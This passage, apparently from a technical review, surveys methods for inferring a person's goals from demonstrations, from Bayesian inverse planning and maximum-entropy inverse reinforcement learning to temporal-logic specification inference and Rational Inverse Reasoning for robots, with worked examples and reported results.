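H, a simple rule of thumb that infers the goal from only the last step, did almost as well as the best planning model in the first experiment because the last step and the whole path pointed to the same goal in most of the animations. H failed on the trials with a gap in the wall, where the earlier detour indicated the goal but the last step was ambiguous.

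The third experiment is the closest to the cracker-box problem, because participants had to decide whether the alien wanted to make a stop on its way. In some conditions the alien passed through an unmarked square before reaching its goal. People expected it to visit that square again if the detour had been long, and more so if it had made the same detour from several starting places. M3 reproduces both effects. A long detour is improbable for an alien with no reason to make it, so seeing one raises the probability that the alien has a subgoal. M3 also gives goals with a subgoal a lower prior, because otherwise every small deviation in a path could be explained as a subgoal. By the same reasoning, a cook who stores the cracker box in several demonstrations, from a different place on the counter each time, almost certainly wants it stored.

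No model matched people's judgments best in all three experiments, but in each one, the model that matched best also gave the animations the highest probability. Baker and colleagues suggest that people first settle on the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen. The close match between models and people is good evidence that people weigh efficiency when they watch something move through a maze. It is weaker evidence about how people judge demonstrations in kitchens, because the participants knew that they were watching an intelligent being with a goal, and distance is an obvious measure of cost in a maze. Even for mazes, Baker and colleagues assumed the cost of each step and did not test whether participants assumed the same costs.

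### Likelihoods from an ordinary planner

Baker's models require the value of every action in every state for every goal. Computing these values is feasible for a maze of 153 squares, but a kitchen with a few dozen movable objects has far too many states to list. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner found a way to use ordinary planners instead, which search for one plan at a time and can solve much larger problems.

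Ramírez and Geffner's first version, *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), did not use probabilities. It keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for that goal contains the observed actions in the right order. Other actions may come in between, so the learner doesn't have to see every action. In one example, someone is rearranging six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The learner sees them take T off A, take R off E, and later pick up T from the table. Each word takes at least 14 actions from the starting position. A 14-action plan for "tray" can include all three observed actions, but including them makes plans for the other two words longer, so only "tray" is kept.

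The 2009 method works only if the demonstrator is perfectly efficient. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) gives the example of someone who wanders across a grid towards one of six places. The path is not part of an optimal plan for any of them, so the method rejects all six, including the place where the person ends up.

The 2010 method replaces the yes-or-no test with a comparison of two costs. For a goal G and observed actions O, let c(G, O) be the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and includes O, and c(G, not O) the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without including O. Under the Boltzmann model, the probabilities of seeing O and of not seeing it have the ratio

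P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β × [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)])

The two probabilities add up to 1, which gives the likelihood:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)]))

Ramírez and Geffner modify the planning domain so that a planner can be made to include or avoid the observed sequence of actions without any changes to the planner itself. They give each observed action an extra effect, a new predicate that becomes true only if the earlier observed actions have already happened in order. When the predicate for the last observed action is true, the plan has included them all in order. The learner calls the planner once with this predicate added to the goal and once with its negation added.

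In the wandering example, straight steps have length 1 and diagonal steps √2. After six steps, the route to place A is 3.17 longer with the observed steps than without them, while for place C the difference is only 0.83. With β = 1, the likelihood of the observed steps is about 4% for A and 30% for C, so at equal priors C is more than seven times as probable as A. As the walk continues, the leading candidates change from A, B and C to C and D, and finally to E, the person's actual destination.

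Ramírez and Geffner compare c(G, O) with the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't match the observations, rather than the cheapest plan of any kind. Their example is an agent that can move only horizontally or vertically and whose first step is up. One possible goal is straight above it, and the others are above it to the left and right. All three have a cheapest plan that begins with a step up, so a comparison with the cheapest plan of any kind would rate them equally. But only the goal straight above would require a detour if the agent began with a step sideways. That goal therefore predicts the first step better and should get a higher probability, as it does when the comparison is with a plan that avoids the step.

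The method can be applied to the kitchen if the domain includes pushing the box aside. Suppose the learner has just seen the box go into storage. Every plan for the store-and-cook goal includes that action, so its likelihood under that goal is 100%. Someone with the cook-only goal could have pushed the box aside instead. If all actions cost the same, cook-only plans with and without storage have the same total cost, so the likelihood under that goal is 50%, and store-and-cook has a probability of 67% at equal priors. If carrying the box to storage costs 5 and pushing it aside costs 2, the cook-only likelihood falls to 5% (with β = 1) and the probability of store-and-cook rises to 95%. The result depends on the action costs, which Ramírez and Geffner all set to 1 in their experiments.

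Those experiments covered six domains. In a version of the block puzzle with 20 candidate words, each demonstration required 40 calls to a planner. With an optimal planner, these calls took between 20 and 35 minutes on average, and the true word was always among the most probable. A greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, took less than a minute but was much less reliable. With it, the learner never ranked the true word highest after seeing a tenth of the actions, and still failed to do so 27% of the time after seeing them all. In a simpler kitchen domain, where the goal was to prepare breakfast, lunch or dinner, the greedy planner was as accurate as the optimal one, at 88% to 100%, and took less than two seconds. The demonstrators in all six domains were programs, and in four of the domains they followed optimal plans, which favors a method that assumes efficient demonstrations.

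The formula also takes a shortcut: it compares only the optimal plan that includes the observed actions with the optimal plan that doesn't, ignoring how many plans there are. If a goal has four optimal plans and one of them includes the observed actions, the formula gives a likelihood of 50%, although a person choosing among the four at random would produce those actions only 25% of the time.

### Learning what the demonstrator finds costly

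Every likelihood so far depends on costs that a researcher chose. Inverse reinforcement learning infers them from behaviour, in the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to each state according to how desirable it is to be there. A cost is a negative reward. The version by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes each path by features, such as the miles of motorway it includes and the number of left turns. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of these features, and its probability is

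P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f is the list of feature totals for the path, θ is the list of weights, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann model applied to whole paths, with the size of the weights taking the place of β.

Ziebart and colleagues derive the formula by requiring the learner's paths to match the demonstrator's on average, with the same mileage on each kind of road and the same number of each kind of turn. Many probability distributions over paths meet this requirement. Following the principle of maximum entropy, they choose the one that spreads probability as evenly as the requirement allows, so that it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match these features. This distribution has the exponential form above.

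To find the weights, the learner starts with a guess and calculates the expected feature totals of the resulting paths. It raises the weight on motorways if the demonstrators drove more motorway miles than expected, and lowers the weight on left turns if they made fewer. It repeats this until the totals match. When actions have predictable results, the procedure can't get stuck on weights that are only better than similar weights, although different reward functions can still explain the same behaviour.

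Applying the Boltzmann model to whole paths avoids a flaw of applying it to one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them start on the same road and divide later. A traveller who chooses at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. These probabilities can change on the way back, because the junctions come in a different order, even though the routes are still equally good. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

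The researchers tested it on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using satellite positioning records of more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments, which they described with 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they used a fifth of the rest to learn the weights and tested the model on the other 7,403. Given the start and end of a trip, they compared each model's predicted route with the one the driver took:

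| Model | Average share of the distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning, an earlier method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gain over choosing at each junction is small. The gap between the learned weights and the fastest route is larger, which shows that even professional drivers consider more than expected travel time. Anyone who inferred a driver's destination by assuming drivers always take the fastest road would weigh routes incorrectly.

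A reward function can express how the demonstrator prefers to work, which a list of end conditions leaves out. For example, it can express how many extra minutes a taxi driver would accept to avoid a hard left turn. It could also penalise tilting a bowl of soup and set how long a detour is worth making to keep the bowl level, provided that tilt is one of the features. But Ziebart and colleagues learned their weights from about 1,850 trips, while a robot watching a cook may have only one demonstration.

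The two approaches work well together. Ziebart and colleagues treated each destination as a place where costs stop, and assumed that drivers have the same road preferences wherever they are going, so the weights learned from one set of trips applied to trips to other places. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), used inverse planning with costs learned from taxi drivers' route choices to infer where a driver was heading from the first part of a route.

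### Measuring the path of the cracker box

A more direct way to get costs for a box on a counter is to compare how far the box moved with how far it needed to move. Huang and colleagues built their system around this comparison. They call statements such as in_storage(cracker_box) task predicates. They also use motion predicates, which are true when an object is not blocking the path that another object takes later in the demonstration. Carrying the box to storage may make one predicate of each kind true, and the system has to decide which one the person intended.

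The system tracks the position and orientation of every object in the video, then cuts the video into segments in which one object moves. It compares the predicates at the start and end of each segment to see what changed. Sometimes the person's goal is easy to infer. If the box reached storage and was never in anything's way, the person wanted it in storage. If it ended up nowhere in particular but opened a path for the bowl, the person wanted it out of the way. When a movement both put the box in storage and opened a path, the system compares how efficiently it served each purpose.

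Let s be where the object started and q where it ended up. For a possible purpose g, the system calculates a weight:

P(path | g) ∝ exp(−[C(s→q) + C\*(q→g) − C\*(s→g)])

C(s→q) is the cost of the path the object took. C\*(q→g) is the lowest cost of finishing the job from where the object ended up, and C\*(s→g) is the lowest cost of doing the whole job from the start. The expression in square brackets is the wasted effort, and the weight falls exponentially as that effort grows. The formula has no separate β, which is the same as setting β to 1.

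The system estimates the shortest path lengths with RRT\*, an algorithm that grows a tree of random movements through free space and keeps shortening the paths it finds. For the task predicate, it searches for a path into the storage region. For the motion predicate, it draws the smallest convex shape around the bowl's later path and searches for the shortest path that moves the box out of that shape.

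Suppose the box's path has a cost of 5, which is also the minimum cost of reaching storage. If the goal was storage, the person wasted no effort, so that explanation gets a weight of exp(0) = 1. If the goal was to move the box out of the bowl's way, and the minimum cost of doing so was 2, the person wasted 3, so that explanation gets a weight of exp(−3), or about 0.05. With equal priors, the probability of storage is 1 / 1.05, or about 95%. If the nearest spot out of the way was almost as far as storage, with a cost of 4.8, the wasted effort is only 0.2. The weight of that explanation rises to 0.82, and the probability of storage falls to 55%.

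In these cases the box ends up satisfying both predicates, so neither goal needs further work and the cost of the observed path cancels out. A rambling route to storage that cost 9 would waste 4 if the goal was storage and 7 if it was clearing the way, and storage would still get 95%. The result depends on how much farther away storage was than the nearest clear spot. If every place in storage is clear of the bowl's path, then any path to storage also clears the way, so the minimum cost of clearing the way is never higher than that of reaching storage. With equal priors, storage then always gets at least 50%.

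In such a kitchen, a learner therefore needs a prior to conclude that the person was only clearing the way. If one cook in ten wants the box put away, the probability that storage was the goal is 69% in the first case and 12% in the second.

After evaluating every segment, the system collects the task predicates it classified as intentional and removes those that were only preconditions for later ones. For example, a person might heat a bowl on the stove and then bring it back to the table. They meant to put the bowl on the stove, but the goal is a cooked meal, so the bowl doesn't need to be on the stove at the end.

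To test the system, Huang and colleagues filmed people in a mock-up kitchen cooking spam or tomato soup by pouring it into a bowl and putting the bowl on a stove. In each task, a cracker box, mustard bottle or sugar box blocked either the pouring or the cooking. Moving this object to a particular region was part of the goal in some tasks but not in others. These variations gave 24 tasks, with four videos of each, or 96 in all. They left out videos in which the tracker lost too many object positions. They repeatedly split the tasks in half at random, using one half for training or for choosing settings and the other for testing.

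In the results below, precision is the share of inferred predicates that belong to the true goal, and recall is the share of the true goal's predicates that the method inferred. The F1 scores combine the two and cover only predicates about the blocking object.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 for the blocking object | Goal exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the final frame | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0% |
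| Every task predicate achieved on the way | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 17% |
| Graphical model of which predicates tend to be goals | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 26% |
| Path efficiency without motion predicates | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 29% |
| Full system | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 47% |

The most informative comparison is with the version without motion predicates. It accepts a task predicate if the path's efficiency for that predicate passes a threshold, without considering a rival explanation for the box's movement. This version did worse on blocking objects than any other method, so the full system's advantage comes from comparing two purposes rather than measuring efficiency for one. The two learned methods had fewer than 50 training videos, so their low scores don't show what they could do with more data.

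Even so, the full system got the whole goal right less than half the time, on a small set of tasks that its developers designed around the ambiguity it was meant to resolve. They also assumed that demonstrators move objects in ways that make their purpose clear. A person who absent-mindedly puts the sugar away while clearing a path would mislead the system.

For the robot test, the system analyzed a video of someone in the mock-up kitchen moving a sugar box out of the way and cooking spam. It inferred that the only goal was to cook the spam and passed that goal to a planner for a Franka Panda arm in a real kitchen. The sugar box was there too, but not in the way, and the robot cooked the spam without moving it. Huang and colleagues present this as an example and report no success rate for the robot.

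### Fewer calls to the planner

Inverse planning can rank only the candidate goals it is given. Long lists of candidates take a lot of computation, because the method of Ramírez and Geffner calls a planner twice for each one. A goal that may include any combination of ten predicates has 1,023 possible versions, and checking them all takes 2,046 calls. Methods for open-ended sets of goals have to search among the candidates instead of checking every one. The results also depend on the accuracy of the cost function, and in most of this work that function is a researcher's guess that people try to minimize distance or the number of actions.

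Some methods use neither the repeated planning nor the costs. One relies on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. A program estimates the landmarks for each candidate goal in advance. As it observes someone, it scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that have occurred, which requires only counting. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with four language models that had no examples or extra training for the task. Each model received the planning domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, and assigned every goal a probability in a single response.

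The test used four planning domains, with an average of about 14 candidate goals per problem. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place.

| Method | Correct with 10% of actions | With 50% | With all actions | Seconds per problem with all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 97.5 |
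| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 9.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 597.9 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, seems to be the most accurate when there is little evidence, but this is partly because it listed more goals. With a tenth of the actions, it returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method, and a longer list is more likely to include the right one. GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied on general knowledge about which goals are plausible and made little use of the actions. Qwen 3.5-9B usually returned no goal. The landmark method was the fastest by a wide margin and, with complete demonstrations, also the most accurate.

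Both approaches still need someone to supply the candidate goals, and counting landmarks doesn't reveal whether storing the cracker box was part of the cook's goal. If the domain allows the cook to push the box aside, the only landmark for the cook-only goal is putting the bowl on the stove. The store-and-cook goal adds a second landmark, storing the box. By the end of the demonstration the cook has done both, so both goals have a perfect score. Counting landmarks requires no cost function, but it ignores how far the cook carried the box.

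## Searching among goals with order, constraints and conditions

So far, a goal has been a list of predicates that must be true at the end, but many tasks also involve order, constraints or conditions. Someone putting utensils into a pot may want the spatula in before the brush. Someone carrying a full mug to a coaster wants it upright the whole way, but a mug that tips over and lands the right way up still meets the end condition. Someone may also want the circles moved to the top right if the scene contains a triangle, and the boxes moved there if it doesn't. This rule has no fixed end state because the objects it applies to depend on the scene.

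Once such goals are allowed, the number of possible explanations for a demonstration grows quickly. *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, which presents a system that infers small programs from demonstrations, includes a survey in which people explained videos of someone rearranging shapes on a table. In the practice clip, the person moves a blue box out of the top-right corner and puts a red circle there. The researchers listed ten explanations as examples. The person may have wanted the red circle in that corner, or all the circles, or everything with a warm colour, or everything except blue boxes. They may have followed a rule that applies only when there is a blue box in the scene. They may also have wanted the blue box on the left for its own sake, the same ambiguity as in the cracker-box example. Inverse planning can rank these explanations only after a person or a system has proposed them.

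### Formulas, automata and programs

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to reason about computer programs, adds time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Its formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of scenes instead of a single one. It has four main operators:

| Operator | True at a given moment if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F p ("eventually") | p is true then or at some later time | F in_pot(brush) |
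| G p ("always") | p is true then and at all later times | G upright(mug) |
| p U q ("until") | q becomes true at some point, and p is true until it does | not in_pot(brush) U in_pot(spatula) |
| X p ("next") | p is true one step later | X hand_empty |

In the "until" example, the brush must stay out of the pot until the spatula is in. "Eventually" (F) is weaker than an end condition. If a cook heats a bowl on the stove and then brings it back to the table, F on_stove(bowl) is true of the demonstration, even though on_stove(bowl) is false in the final scene.

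An automaton can represent the same kind of goal as a chart. Its states are stages of the task, and its arrows are subgoals that move the task from one stage to the next. The task is complete when it reaches a state marked as final. Two routes to the same final state are two acceptable ways of doing the task.

A program is more flexible, because it can count, compare and choose among objects before it returns a goal. The rule about triangles takes four lines in a simplified version of the notation that *Rational Inverse Reasoning* uses:

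```
def explanation(scene):
    triangles = [x for x in scene if x.shape == "triangle"]
    chosen = "circle" if triangles else "box"
    return Achieve({At(x, TopRight) for x in scene if x.shape == chosen})
```

In a scene with a triangle and two circles, this program returns a goal with two predicates, one for each circle. Without the triangle, it returns a goal about boxes.

No learner can check all of these candidates. Eight subtasks allow 431,723,379 consistent sets of rules about which must come before which. If the learner must also decide which of the eight are required and whether one safety rule applies, there are about 221 billion possible goals, and checking one per second would take 7,000 years. The number of possible programs is unlimited, because any program can be made longer.

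### Earlier searches

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) made the search manageable by fixing the form of the formula. Every candidate has three parts: conditions that must always hold, subtasks the demonstrator must eventually complete, and pairs of subtasks that must happen in a certain order. A person supplies the predicates and the possible subtasks, and the learner decides which belong in the formula. It samples formulas by making one random change after another, and tends to keep the changes that make the formula more probable.

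Shah and colleagues' likelihood doesn't require a planner. A formula that joins N conditions with "and" has 2ᴺ possible patterns of true and false conditions, and only one makes the whole formula true. They treat the patterns as equally likely in advance, so the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the formula is proportional to 2ᴺ and doubles with each extra condition. When they tried a likelihood without this factor, the learner favoured simple formulas that fitted every demonstration but ruled out very little.

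For a real task, they used motion capture to record 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. The true formula required people to keep their wrists from getting too close to a centrepiece throughout, put each piece needed for the meal in its place, and put down the dinner plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. The results depended on the prior. With a prior that sorts subtasks into separate chains, the true formula was always among the learner's five most probable. With a prior that arranges subtasks in trees and favours longer sequences, the learner added rules that weren't part of the task. Even after all 71 demonstrations, its best formula required the fork to go down before the spoon.

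People had done this in 67 of the 71 demonstrations. The researchers had set each violation to cancel the support of four demonstrations that satisfied the rule, so the four violations were not enough to remove it. A robot that followed the rule would still set the table correctly, but if the fork was missing, it would not be allowed to put down the spoon.

The search was slow, taking about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50 in a simulated navigation task. TempLogIn, a rival method that searches formulas systematically, had not finished after 24 hours when the formulas had five clauses. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), by the same group, extended the approach to include examples of failure and applied it to simulated air-combat exercises. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*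 (2019) also extended it, adapting a method related to the maximum-entropy one for taxi routes to estimate the probability of a task specification. It kept the running time polynomial in the length of an episode instead of exponential.

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, built an automaton directly, without using formulas. Their method finds positions where objects often come to rest across the demonstrations, discards those that match starting positions, and treats the others as subgoals. Each state of the automaton is the set of subgoals completed so far. The method counts how often demonstrators went from one state to another, and the robot follows the most common route.

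From nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks, the learner produced an automaton with six possible orders, which are all the ways to interleave the two stacks if each bottom block is placed before its top block. When the camera could not find the yellow block, the robot switched to another permitted order. The automaton can also permit orders that nobody demonstrated, because demonstrations that complete the same subgoals in different orders reach the same state, and the remaining steps of one can then follow the first steps of another. The method was much faster than an alternative that used a general-purpose logic solver, which ran out of time on tasks with more than three subgoals.

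Baert and colleagues still had to choose by hand which features of the scene could define a subgoal. In their block tasks, each subgoal is a position for a specific object, so the automaton cannot represent "the largest triangle", which may be a different object next time. The algorithm also identifies subgoals by frequency alone. If the cracker box was in the bowl's way in every demonstration and the cook always moved it to storage, putting it in storage would become a subgoal, whether or not the cook wanted it there.

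### Guessing first and checking afterwards

People do not seem to go through long lists of goals either. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, asked people to guess which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. Their model of the guessers proposes possible words based on subgoals that often occur together, then uses inverse planning to test each word against the actions. The model was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words, but used a fraction of the computation and predicted people's guesses better. It also reproduced people's mistakes when early clues pointed to the wrong word.

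Ben Zandonati, Tomás Lozano-Pérez and Leslie Pack Kaelbling applied this approach to programs in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (RIR), which they posted in 2025 and later revised. The guesses come from a vision-language model, which is trained on text and images and can describe a video and write code. A task and motion planner, which chooses both the steps and the physical movements that carry them out, then scores each guess.

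The learner receives one to three demonstrations. In the robot version, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset operates the robot's arm, so the recording shows movements the robot can make itself. RIR reconstructs the objects in three dimensions and works out which predicates are true in each frame. The vision-language model then receives the demonstrations, the reconstructed scene, some example programs and instructions to keep its programs short and general. In the robot tests, it proposed five programs at a time.

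Each program returns a goal that combines three constructions. Achieve lists predicates that must be true together, Sequence puts goals in order, and Constrain adds a condition that must hold while the robot pursues a goal. For example, putting utensils into a pot in size order is a Sequence with one Achieve for each utensil. A Constrain around that Sequence can require the utensils to stay upright.

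RIR first checks whether the demonstration satisfies this goal. If the program requires the brush to go in first and the demonstrator started with the spatula, the program gets a likelihood of zero. Many programs pass this test, including most of the ten explanations for the blue box and red circle, so RIR must also rank them.

### Two rationality parameters

A demonstrator who isn't perfectly efficient may choose a roundabout strategy or carry out a good one clumsily. RIR applies the Boltzmann model separately to the choice of strategy and to the movements, with a rationality parameter for each. The parameter β_plan sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers efficient strategies, such as putting the mug straight on the coaster instead of moving the coaster first. The parameter β_traj sets how strongly they prefer efficient movements within the chosen strategy. In the tests with flat shapes,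 β_plan was 0.5 and β_traj was 1.

To compare strategies, RIR needs a cost for each. The cost of the cheapest possible movement would be misleading, because a strategy may depend on one lucky grasp. RIR therefore samples many movements for each strategy and combines them:

robust cost = −(1/β_traj) × log(average of exp(−β_traj × cost))

Movements that are impossible or break the goal's conditions count as zero in the average. Suppose RIR samples ten movements for each of two strategies. With the first strategy, one movement works at a cost of 1 and the other nine hit an obstacle. With the second, all ten work at a cost of 2. If β_traj is 1, the robust cost is 3.3 for the first strategy and 2 for the second. A demonstrator would choose the second, more reliable strategy 66% of the time if β_plan is 0.5 and 93% of the time if β_plan is 2.

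Sampling so many movements for so many programs would normally take too long. The robot version generates the samples in parallel on a graphics processor and stores them. Programs that produce the same goal in the demonstrated scene can then share samples, even if their code differs.

### Plans the demonstrator didn't choose

The probability of a strategy depends on the alternatives. For each candidate goal, RIR divides the demonstration into steps to find the strategies that match it, then uses the planner to find other strategies that would reach the same goal. If the demonstrator's strategy was much less efficient than the alternatives, the goal becomes less probable.

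Huang and colleagues used the same reasoning to compare two purposes for the cracker box's path. In RIR, the planner generates the alternatives and can do so for any goal a program can express.

### Credit for specificity

Comparing effort can't reveal every constraint. Keeping a mug upright may take no more effort than letting it tilt, so someone who doesn't care about its angle could still keep it upright. That would be a coincidence, though, and RIR gives a higher score to goals under which the mug is expected to stay upright.

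RIR measures how unlikely the coincidence is by starting with a weaker goal and adding conditions one at a time. It might begin with putting the mug down anywhere, then require the mug to be on the coaster, and then to stay upright. At each step, it calculates what fraction of the sampled movements for the weaker goal also meet the new condition, giving more weight to more efficient movements. Suppose one in five movements that put the mug down put it on the coaster, and one in ten of those keep it upright. Together, the two conditions multiply the likelihood of the full goal by 5 × 10 = 50. Under Shah and colleagues' rule, each condition would multiply the likelihood by 2, however easy it was to meet by accident.

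RIR adds conditions one at a time because a limited sample of movements for the weakest goal may not include any that meet every condition. The results are approximate because the planner doesn't sample movements evenly.

For one demonstration and one matching strategy, the score is roughly

log-likelihood ≈ log P(strategy) − β_traj × cost of the movement + credit for specificity

If several strategies match, RIR sums their likelihoods. When there are several demonstrations, it sums their log-likelihoods, so it rules out any program that fails to fit even one demonstration.

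A condition gets the same credit whether it is a requirement or a habit, because a person who always holds mugs upright produces the same evidence as one who was told to. A condition that no one intended can also get a lot of credit if it is hard to meet by chance. RIR relies partly on the vision-language model to avoid proposing strange conditions, and it can also penalize long programs.

### Feedback from the planner

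RIR returns the scores to the vision-language model and explains what went wrong, such as which subgoal came too early or which constraint the demonstration broke. The model keeps the high-scoring programs and proposes replacements for the others. In one tidying task, it proposed a program that put the utensils away before the other items. The planner's feedback showed that the demonstrator had finished these stages in the opposite order. In a later revision, the model kept the correct order and added a constraint that the utensils must be upright, on the grounds that people usually place long tools neatly in a cup.

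RIR normally repeats this for three rounds, then selects the program with the highest score. For simple tasks, most of the improvement came in the first round, while tasks with conditions or ordered steps needed more rounds. The search isn't guaranteed to find the right program. If the vision-language model never proposes it, the planner can't score it, and RIR selects the highest-scoring wrong program.

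### The tests with flat shapes

The main test was 35 simulated tasks in which someone moves coloured shapes around a flat table. In 25 "spatial" tasks, the learner mostly has to work out which objects matter and where they should go, for example the largest box and the bottom-left corner. The other ten also involve order, conditions or counting, such as moving the object whose colour differs from the rest, or placing three objects in order of size.

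The comparison system used the same vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave it the reconstructed scene and possible breakdowns of the demonstration into steps. The model could revise its answers but got no feedback from the planner. The researchers tested each inferred program in new scenes, using three sets of objects with five starting layouts each. A trial succeeded if the resulting behaviour met the demonstrator's true goal.

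| Tasks | Demonstrations | RIR | Without planner scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| With order, conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Two extra demonstrations nearly doubled RIR's success on the spatial tasks but made little difference to the vision-language model on its own. The model can propose a reasonable explanation for one video, but it seems poor at using further videos to rule explanations out. GPT-4o had a similar problem with longer lists of actions in Gusmão and colleagues' test.

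The comparison doesn't show which part of the scoring matters most. The system without planner scoring doesn't compare strategies, give credit for specificity, or check that the demonstration satisfies the goal. That check alone could account for much of the difference, because it eliminates any program that fits the first video but contradicts the second.

The tasks are hard for people too. In the survey, 24 participants described each task after one video and again after three, and the researchers excluded one person who had misunderstood the instructions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was equivalent to the true program, and people checked its judgments. RIR's best guess after three demonstrations was right more often than people's answers after one, though people did better than RIR with the same number of videos. RIR matched people when any of its top five guesses could count as correct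 and beat them when any of its top ten could, but each person gave only one answer.

### Four tasks on a robot

Zandonati and colleagues also tested RIR on a Franka FR3 robot arm with four longer tasks:

- Put blocks into bowls of the same colour, then put the remaining blocks in another container.
- Put fruit in a bowl, then stand utensils upright in a pot or cup.
- Stand utensils upright in a cup, then put cans in a cardboard box.
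- Stack blocks in the order of the rainbow.

The experiments used Gemini 3 Pro to propose programs and ran three trials per task, each with different demonstrations. RIR found the right program in 75% of cases after both one and three demonstrations, succeeding on the same three tasks each time. No version without planner scoring found the right program for any task.

The researchers then reconstructed new scenes from camera images and tested in simulation whether the plans would achieve the true goal. RIR succeeded 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. One passage of the paper gives 57% as the result for a single demonstration, but the detailed results make clear that it is for three. Without planner scoring, the success rate after three demonstrations was 10%, because a wrong program can accidentally have the right effect in some scenes.

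RIR's success rate was below 75% because the planner sometimes couldn't find a way to execute the right program in a cluttered scene. The share of correct programs was the same after one demonstration and three, so the researchers attribute the improvement from 42% to 57% to smaller refinements, such as more accurate rules for selecting objects or applying constraints. Some refined programs came closer to the true one but still didn't count as equivalent. On the physical robot, there were further failures because the arm sometimes missed or dropped objects and carried out each plan without checking its progress.

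Four tasks are too few to estimate how often RIR would infer the right goal for a new one. Even if they were a random sample of tabletop tasks, three successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true success rate, and no successes, the result without planner scoring, would give 0% to 60%. The 12 trials add little information because the outcome depended on the task, not on the particular demonstrations. The tasks also weren't a random sample. All four involve sorting, tidying or stacking, and a model trained on text and images may recognise a rainbow or a tidy cup of utensils without much evidence from the planner.

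RIR also still needs a planning domain. A program can select objects by almost any property, and can even use a vision-language model to identify the fluffy ones, but the goal it returns has to use conditions that the perception system can check and the planner can satisfy. The robot could only pick up, place and drop objects. RIR would not be able to handle a demonstration of wiping a counter, just as CERIL could not.

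### Vision-language models on their own

Several systems from 2026 give a vision-language model a larger role. In *Show-Harness* (2026), the model processes frames from one video and writes a short outline for a planning prompt. The outline has a line about what the demonstration achieves and a list of actions, objects and destinations. This may be enough for a simple task. For the cracker box, the list would presumably include the trip to storage, and the planning model would have to determine whether the robot should repeat it.

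Some results don't test goal inference, though they appear to. *PDDL-ART* (2026) turns demonstrations into a planning domain and a problem for a planner to solve, and compares this method with vision-language models that write the plan directly. Those models receive a task description as well as the images, so they don't have to infer the goal.

In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models with 8,000 questions about real videos, covering how things move, how a scene looks from another viewpoint and what people are trying to do. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57% correctly, while 11 people averaged 91%, with the lowest scoring 85%. The leading models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

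Gu and colleagues tested whether the models could see what they needed to by pairing 200 of the questions with simpler ones about something visible in the same frames. Six of the seven models they tested this way got between 71% and 86% of the simpler questions right, at least 32 percentage points better than on the original questions. Failing to notice the relevant object therefore can't explain most of their errors. In a sample of 300 errors from three models, the most common kinds were losing track of where and when things happened and confusing one viewpoint with another.

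These results don't isolate the ability to infer goals. A small set of paired questions, some of which contrasted movement with intention, showed no reliable difference in difficulty. Understanding movement and inferring intentions also seem to overlap. When the researchers trained a small model on questions about intentions, its accuracy rose by 7.3 points on intentions and 1.4 on movement. Training on questions about movement raised accuracy by 4.3 points on intentions and 6.0 on movement.

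Another test, IntentQA, is specifically about intentions, but it offers a set of possible answers for each video. Inferring a goal without such a list is harder. *IntentVLM* (2026) reports human accuracy of 78% on IntentQA, so people disagree with the official answer 22% of the time even though it is among the options.

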